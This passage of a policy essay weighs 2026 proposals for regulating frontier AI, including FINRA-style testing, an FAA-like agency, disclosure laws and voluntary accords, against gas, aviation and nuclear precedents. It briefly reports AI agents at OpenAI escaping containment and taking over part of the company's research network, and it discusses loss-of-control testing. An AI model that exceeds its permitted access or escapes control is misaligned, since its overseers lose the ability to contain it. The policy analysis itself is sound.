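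Progress on real work may also be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of research task its models could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her organisation, Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But the pace could increase. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

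If the doubling time were twice as long, the increase over 15 months would still be more than fourfold. So the exact figure matters less than the kind of duty a regulator imposes. A duty to log incidents, keep records and admit inspectors would still make sense after several doublings, but a list of forbidden abilities or required tests would need regular updates. Those updates could be quick if the law let the regulator amend the list as CISA amends its list of software flaws.

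### Should compulsion wait until the tests work?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

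The best argument for this order is that a regulator that makes a method compulsory too early may have to withdraw it. PHMSA did so when it suspended its conversion of API's recommendations into requirements. A voluntary period would show which tests work and whether 30 days is long enough. Industry money could also help the body hire people a government agency can't afford. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

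Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis answers that the voluntary stage is temporary and that companies will want the prestige of having a model important enough to test. That prestige might attract developers, but only those that expect to pass. The plan also sets no date for making testing compulsory, and the companies paying for the body could benefit from delay. PHMSA's first advice on gas storage stayed voluntary for 19 years. Congress could deal with much of this objection by setting a date in advance.

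Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to have the power from the start to block dangerous models, through an agency he compares to the FAA. According to The Decoder, the agency would require qualified outsiders to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. If the government waits until everyone agrees on the tests, nobody will have a proper legal power to stop a model that has clearly failed one, and officials may improvise, as they did with export controls in June.

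Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic replies that small companies would be exempt, since its rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those thresholds protect a start-up but not a challenger close to catching up. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same point about OpenAI's rival plan, comparing its requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

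Officials might also misuse the power. After the June shutdown, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against any company "that becomes inconvenient". Anthropic says its framework includes safeguards against misuse. The court test in its October draft bill would make abuse harder, but officials might rarely be able to prove that a biological attack was imminent before somebody started preparing one.

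### Disclosure or minimum standards?

Ziosi and her co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi's team favours starting with disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which had Governor Gavin Newsom's backing and used the motto "trust but verify".

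The gas storage rule supports their case, because PHMSA wrote it without knowing how much the required tests would reduce leaks. Disclosure can give a regulator the missing evidence before it commits to a method. For instance, OpenAI's logs show which warnings its staff missed and which safeguards were absent.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law lets a developer report a risk without having to reduce it. The Carnegie writers accept that SB 53 should not be the last word and want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That answer is reasonable for escaped agents, which produce plenty of incidents, provided that developers have to report near misses. It is weaker for biological weapons, where a regulator may have only test results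 to go on before a disaster.

ARI wants binding federal standards now. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes them for developers that have begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the government would set a minimum standard for the frameworks and send examiners to check both the framework and the company's conduct.

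Officials could also halt a model's development or use immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would let the government act as fast as it did in June, but a judge would soon review the decision. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

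ARI mainly argues that developers can't be left to set their own limits. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments over the past two years.

Nobody yet knows how to write some of the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, in discussing OpenAI's plan, that there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Officials would have to develop the methods with the companies they were measuring. ARI's answer is to start with safeguards that developers have already promised or shown to be practical, add government and independent research, and revise the minimum standard on a fixed schedule.

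That would work for duties such as monitoring tests, where good practice already exists. It is less convincing as a way to decide how much biological knowledge is too much. The cycle would also have to be short, because on METR's trend, task length would grow about tenfold even between annual reviews. ARI recognises this problem and would require quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. It also acknowledges that its threshold of 10^26 operations will become less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

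### Are promises enough for now?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives qualified support to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The accord lets companies change their controls as models change, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule. The promises may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public commitment. If something goes wrong, audit records could help a court decide whether the company was careless or had met the best standards of the time.

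Cato objects that a new developer might refuse to sign the accord, that nobody has defined the "robust" controls the companies promised, and that the government has not said when it might intervene or which powers it would use. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the accord as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed it, but accepts that this would take time. ARI's complaint about abandoned commitments is more serious, because a company could also abandon the accord after signing it.

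If the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a guide, promises work best where companies would suffer the harm themselves. OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own research network, so the company has a strong interest in containing them. A developer would suffer much less of the harm from an epidemic, so a promise to prevent one needs more outside enforcement.

### What the nuclear and aviation comparisons are good for

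Amodei's comparison with aircraft supports giving an AI regulator some of the FAA's powers. The FAA approves designs before sale, requires manufacturers to report defects and can ground every aircraft of a type. But an aircraft has one main purpose, and its design changes slowly. A frontier model has many uses, from writing poems to attacking networks, and its developer may change it a week after it is approved. Even for aircraft, approval doesn't guarantee safety, as the 737 MAX showed.

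Amodei himself thinks the comparison may stop holding, "perhaps relatively soon", because the strongest systems may be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" (quoted in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, 2026). That would call for a different kind of regulation, since airlines are free to fly approved aircraft, but governments try to control who may possess weapons material at all.

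Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many ordinary uses, exists as digital files that are hard to detect, and is developing quickly and unpredictably, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

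Secrecy is one example. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that even that level of security would not keep rival AI developers far behind. A government that restricts a dangerous model at home should therefore expect to gain some time, but not a permanent monopoly.

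### Few developers, but copies that nobody can recall

A hosted model is in one respect easier to regulate than anything in the older cases, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and they can change or withdraw a hosted one within hours. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide on the day it received the export-control letter, whereas Southwest needed weeks to check its fan blades and PHMSA gave gas companies seven years to assess all their wells. Even a regulator that is slow to notice a fault in a hosted model can have the model withdrawn from every user at once.

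That advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and many of the leading open models are Chinese. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from every country, but he has not explained how a US body would make Chinese companies comply. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues instead that broad access makes people safer.

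David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, sees foreign competition as a reason not to require government approval of AI models. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, he said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for such approval. He is right that a US rule can't bind every developer, and American companies could lose customers if reviews are slow. But requiring companies to contain agents during tests would probably not give China much of an advantage, since a company also loses time when its agents take over its network. OpenAI's investigation and repairs delayed its research considerably.

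Restrictions on the strongest hosted models can also give defenders time. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can use it to repair their products before an open model with the same ability appears. The same delay could help against biological weapons, but only if governments used it to set up gene screening and watch for outbreaks, and regulators did not wait for a first incident before acting.
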